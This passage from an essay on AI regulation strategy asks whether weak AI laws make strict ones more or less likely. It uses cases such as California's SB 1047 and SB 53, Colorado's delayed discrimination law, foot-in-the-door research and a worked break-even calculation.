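Similarly, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay therefore recommends having legislation drafted and ready for when a disaster makes it possible to pass. Drafting takes little work, and it lets people prepare a strict law without spending every year trying to pass it.

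### Broad laws that slipped

Ambitious laws can also pass and then have little effect. Colorado's discrimination law is the clearest American case. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and it required the companies that develop and use them to take reasonable care from 1 February 2026. In August 2025, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, and before then they replaced the law with a weaker one, so the original duties never applied.

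The EU also postponed its rules for high-risk uses by a year or more, while its duties for frontier models went ahead on schedule.

These delays are evidence against broad laws more than strict ones. A law on hiring and lending affects thousands of employers and banks, all of which can lobby legislators. A law on frontier AI affects a handful of developers, some of which support regulation. But narrow rules can fail too. New York's release ban applied only to the largest developers, and it was still dropped.

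A strict provision can even be easier to pass as part of a broad law. The EU's duties for frontier AI developers are one chapter of a very long act, and much of the debate was about other chapters. A separate EU law covering only five or six companies, most of them American, might have drawn more concentrated opposition.

### Do small requests lead to large ones?

Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1960s. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign on the same subject. Psychologists call this the "foot-in-the-door" effect, and a common explanation is that people who have helped once come to see themselves as helpful.

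A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues covered fifteen years of such experiments and found mixed evidence. In some studies, a small request made people less likely to agree to a large one. Dickens looked for better evidence on regulation, but he says this evidence, though not rigorous, is the most rigorous he could find.

The foot-in-the-door effect transfers poorly to legislatures. The homeowner who accepted the small sign is the same person who hears the second request, usually within days or weeks, but a legislature that passes a weak law may have many new members by the time a strong one comes up. Companies also have years to organise against the next bill, while nobody lobbies homeowners between the two requests. And because the burdens a legislator imposes fall mostly on other people, her vote for a law may reflect what voters want more than how she sees herself.

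California's experience looks more like the opposite technique, which psychologists call "door-in-the-face": someone makes a large request, is refused, and then wins agreement to a smaller one. Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and later signed the more modest SB 53. Two decisions by one governor are weak evidence, but they suggest that campaigning for a strict law can help a modest one pass even when the strict law fails.

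### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a weak law has a direct value of 0.5 and a strong law has a value of 10. A year of work by an advocacy group would raise the weak law's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, or the strong law's by 3.

The weak law may also change the chance of getting the strong one later. Call that change Δ, so that Δ = +0.02 means two percentage points more. The two ways to spend the year are then worth:

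- weak bill: 0.5 × (0.5 + 10Δ)
- strong bill: 0.03 × 10 = 0.3

| Effect of the weak law on the strong one's chances (Δ) | Value of working on the weak bill | Value of working on the strong bill |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| +0.01 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |

The weak bill is the better investment only if it raises the strong law's chances by more than one percentage point, but the weak law is worth having unless it lowers those chances by more than five points. If the effect falls between those two values, it makes sense to do as Dickens does and welcome a weak law when it passes, but work on something else.

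Yudkowsky would set the weak law's direct value at zero, so he should work on it only if it raised the chance of a strong law by more than six percentage points. Koonin doubts that a strong law on development would achieve anything, so he could set the strong law's value at zero and choose the weak law regardless of its effect on the chance of a strong one.

The result also depends on the assumption that a year's work would raise the strong law's chances by 3 percentage points. If it would raise them by only one point, that work is worth 0.1, and the weak bill is the better choice unless Δ is below −0.03. But if campaigning for the strong law also raised the weak law's chances by 10 points, as SB 1047 might have done for SB 53, the campaign would be worth 0.37 in the first row of the table and would be the better choice there too.

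People can read a bill and see which of its features would help or obstruct a stronger one, even though nobody can measure a change of two percentage points in the chance of a future law.

### What could make a weak law help or hurt

Preemption is the most dangerous feature of a weak law. Suppose the states have an 8% chance of passing a strong law, and a weak federal law would cut it to 3% by barring them from legislating on the subject. Then Δ is −0.05 and the weak law is worth nothing overall. The July version of the FRONTIER Act carries this risk because its preemption clause has no end date. Floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules, mostly removes the problem. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but they were never likely to pass a strong frontier law.

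A sunset clause, which makes part of a law expire, can help or hurt supporters of safety rules, depending on which part expires. If preemption expires after three years, as in the first federal draft, Congress has to return to the subject or let states regulate again. If the safety duties expire instead, supporters have to persuade Congress to renew them, and opponents get their way if Congress does nothing.

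Regulation fatigue sets in when lawmakers or voters think they have already dealt with a problem. Kuperman gives the example of asbestos, which many Americans thought was already banned long before the Environmental Protection Agency banned its main remaining form in 2024. There is a hint of the same thing in Newsom's veto message for SB 1047, where he mentioned more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed in the previous month. He might have vetoed the bill anyway, but the smaller laws let him point to action he had already taken. Supporters can reduce this risk by saying plainly what a weak law leaves undone, though that is awkward to do while celebrating its passage.

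The best reason to expect a weak law to help is that it can create a new institution, provided that institution has the power to act. New York's office can tighten its own rules, while California's Office of Emergency Services can't change what counts as an incident. Even a capable institution can become an excuse for delay. Newsom also cited the federal AI Safety Institute's unfinished guidance when he explained his veto.

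Disclosure could also make a strict law easier to enforce. SB 1047 would have let courts compare a company's precautions with those of its rivals. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, so a court applying a law like SB 1047 would have frameworks to compare. But if most of them are vague, a company could defend its own vague framework as normal for the industry.
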